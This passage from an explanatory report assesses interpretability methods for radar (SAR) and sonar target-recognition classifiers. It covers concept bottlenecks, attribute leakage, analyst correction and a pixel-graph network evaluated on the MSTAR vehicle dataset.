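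The evidence for interpretability comes from automatic measurements. Component images of the same vehicle type resembled one another, and the decomposition reconstructed the features with small errors. But two mostly empty images can also resemble each other, and a small reconstruction error does not show that a component represents what it is named for. The researchers plot the class weights rescaled to run from 1 to 10, so the plots don't show whether a component counts for or against a class. They did not test whether an analyst could use the weights to predict a label or catch an error.

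### Concept bottlenecks

Analysts describe vehicles by turrets and tracks more often than by three-sided corners. A concept bottleneck uses such descriptions directly. One network g converts the image into scores for named attributes, and a second model f converts those scores into a class:

attributes = g(image), class = f(attributes)

Schwartz and colleagues' bird classifier had this form, with a decision tree as f. A weighted sum would also be easy to follow, but g usually remains a black box.

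The list of attributes limits the accuracy. Suppose a radar designer chooses tracks, turret, long gun and bulldozer blade. The T-62 and T-72 tanks have the same attributes, as do the BTR-60 and BTR-70 carriers. Even with perfect attributes, the best f can do is pick the more common member of each pair. In the 2,425-chip version of the MSTAR test, it would mislabel 196 tanks and 195 carriers, which caps its accuracy at 83.9%. Counting road wheels would separate the tanks, since the T-62 has five on each side and the T-72 has six, but the network would have to count them in an image with 30-centimetre resolution.

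The loss of accuracy depends on the task and the chosen attributes. If the attributes capture everything that distinguishes the classes, the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. A designer can also restore accuracy by letting some information bypass the attributes, but then the attributes no longer fully explain the label.

An analyst can correct a bottleneck by hand. Suppose the network gives a vehicle a score of 0.9 for tracks and 0.4 for a turret, and f uses these rules:

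tank = 2 × tracks + 3 × turret

bulldozer = 2 × tracks + 3 × (1 − turret)

The totals are 3.0 for a tank and 3.6 for a bulldozer. If the analyst sees a turret and sets its score to 1, the totals become 4.8 and 1.8, and the label changes from bulldozer to tank. The analyst can't correct a decision in a comparable way with a heat map.

The gain from having an analyst correct attributes depends on the analyst's accuracy as well as the network's. Suppose a label needs three correct attributes, and the network gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The label is then right 85.7% of the time. If an analyst replaces the network's reading of one attribute and is always correct, this rises to 90.3%. If the analyst is correct only 90% of the time, it falls to 81.2%. Correction is therefore probably less useful for SAR images, in which few people can reliably see a gun barrel,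 than for bird photographs, in which birdwatchers can check the colour of a wing.

### When attribute scores carry other information

The accuracy limit above holds only if f receives yes-or-no attributes. With scores between 0 and 1, the network can pass on information that the attribute's name does not cover. It might learn to give the T-62 a turret score near 0.91 and the T-72 a score near 0.97. Both scores indicate a turret, but f can tell the tanks apart by checking whether the score exceeds 0.94. This is called leakage, and joint training encourages it because every distinction that helps predict the label lowers the loss.

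Leakage also means that correcting a feature's score can make the label wrong. In this example, an analyst who notices a turret on a T-62 and raises the turret score to 1 would change the label from T-62 to T-72.

A tester can look for leakage by rounding the scores to 0 or 1 and measuring the fall in accuracy. Another check is to count the attributes. Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations, so f can output at most four classes, and its accuracy on a test with ten equally common classes cannot exceed 40%. If unrounded scores for the same two attributes gave 90%, at least fifty points would have come from information other than the named attributes. To prevent this, designers can train f on the true attributes, separately from g, and pass only rounded scores from g to f, which removes any accuracy that depended on leakage.

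Even with rounding, g can infer an attribute from the wrong evidence. The 2,425-chip version of MSTAR has one individual vehicle per class in its training set, so every T-72 chip has the same list of fixed attributes. A network could recognise the vehicle from the patch of grass around it and then report that it has a turret. The explanation would be false even though every attribute was correct. A better test would use attributes that vary within a class, such as fuel drums or a turned turret, or have the network predict attributes for vehicles that were not in its training set.

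### A graph of pixels

A graph network represents its input as points joined by links, which can be readable when the points stand for recognisable parts. *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies one to SAR images to give military commanders more information than a label. Each point in its graph is a single pixel, linked to its eight neighbours. Averaging a pixel with those neighbours is the same as sliding a 3 × 3 filter with equal weights over the image, so the points and links are no more meaningful than the inputs of a convolutional network.

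The system also shows the probabilities of the leading classes and the pixels that contributed most to the label. It scored 99.2% on MSTAR, which Wijeratne and colleagues call the highest accuracy in their comparison. This is consistent with one of their two tables, where a convolutional network with attention scores 92.35%. In the other table, that network scores 99.30% and an older one scores 92.35%. If the second table is right, the graph network is 0.1 points behind, although its researchers say it is smaller and needs less computation.

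Correct labels mostly relied on the vehicle and its shadow, while wrong ones often relied on the background. Wijeratne and colleagues advise commanders to take this into account when a label is wrong, but commanders do not know which labels are wrong. A usable warning would have to use the highlighted pixels, and its value would depend on how often correct labels also rely on the background. If all 8 errors in 1,000 chips relied on the background, along with 5% of the correct labels, the warning would appear on about 58 chips, of which only 14% would be mislabelled.

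The class probabilities may be more useful in some cases. When the system mistook a BTR-70 for another vehicle, the BMP-2, it assigned a probability of 46% to the wrong class and 39% to the right one. A commander who saw both figures would have reason to hesitate without having to interpret any pixels. The study includes examples of these displays but no test of whether commanders make better decisions with them.

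Zhou and colleagues describe two other radar designs with more meaningful parts. One builds up a graph from individual components to the whole target. The other, EMWaveNet, has layers that follow the formulas for how radar waves travel. In both, an engineer can say what a layer represents before training. As with LISTA, the question is how much of that meaning remains afterward.

### Physical quantities in sonar

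Xu and colleagues list integrating physical knowledge as a future direction for explainable underwater recognition, so sonar designers have less to build on. A sonar bottleneck could start with the propeller's rotation rate and number of blades. An operator can check both against the lines in the loudness spectrum, which is easier than confirming most radar attributes.

These quantities also vary within a class, so a network cannot infer them from the type of ship alone. The same variation makes them weaker evidence for the label. If 60% of tankers and 40% of tugs had four blades, a classifier that used only this difference would be right 60% of the time on equal numbers of tankers and tugs. To do better, it would need more named measurements or an unnamed feature that the operator could not check.
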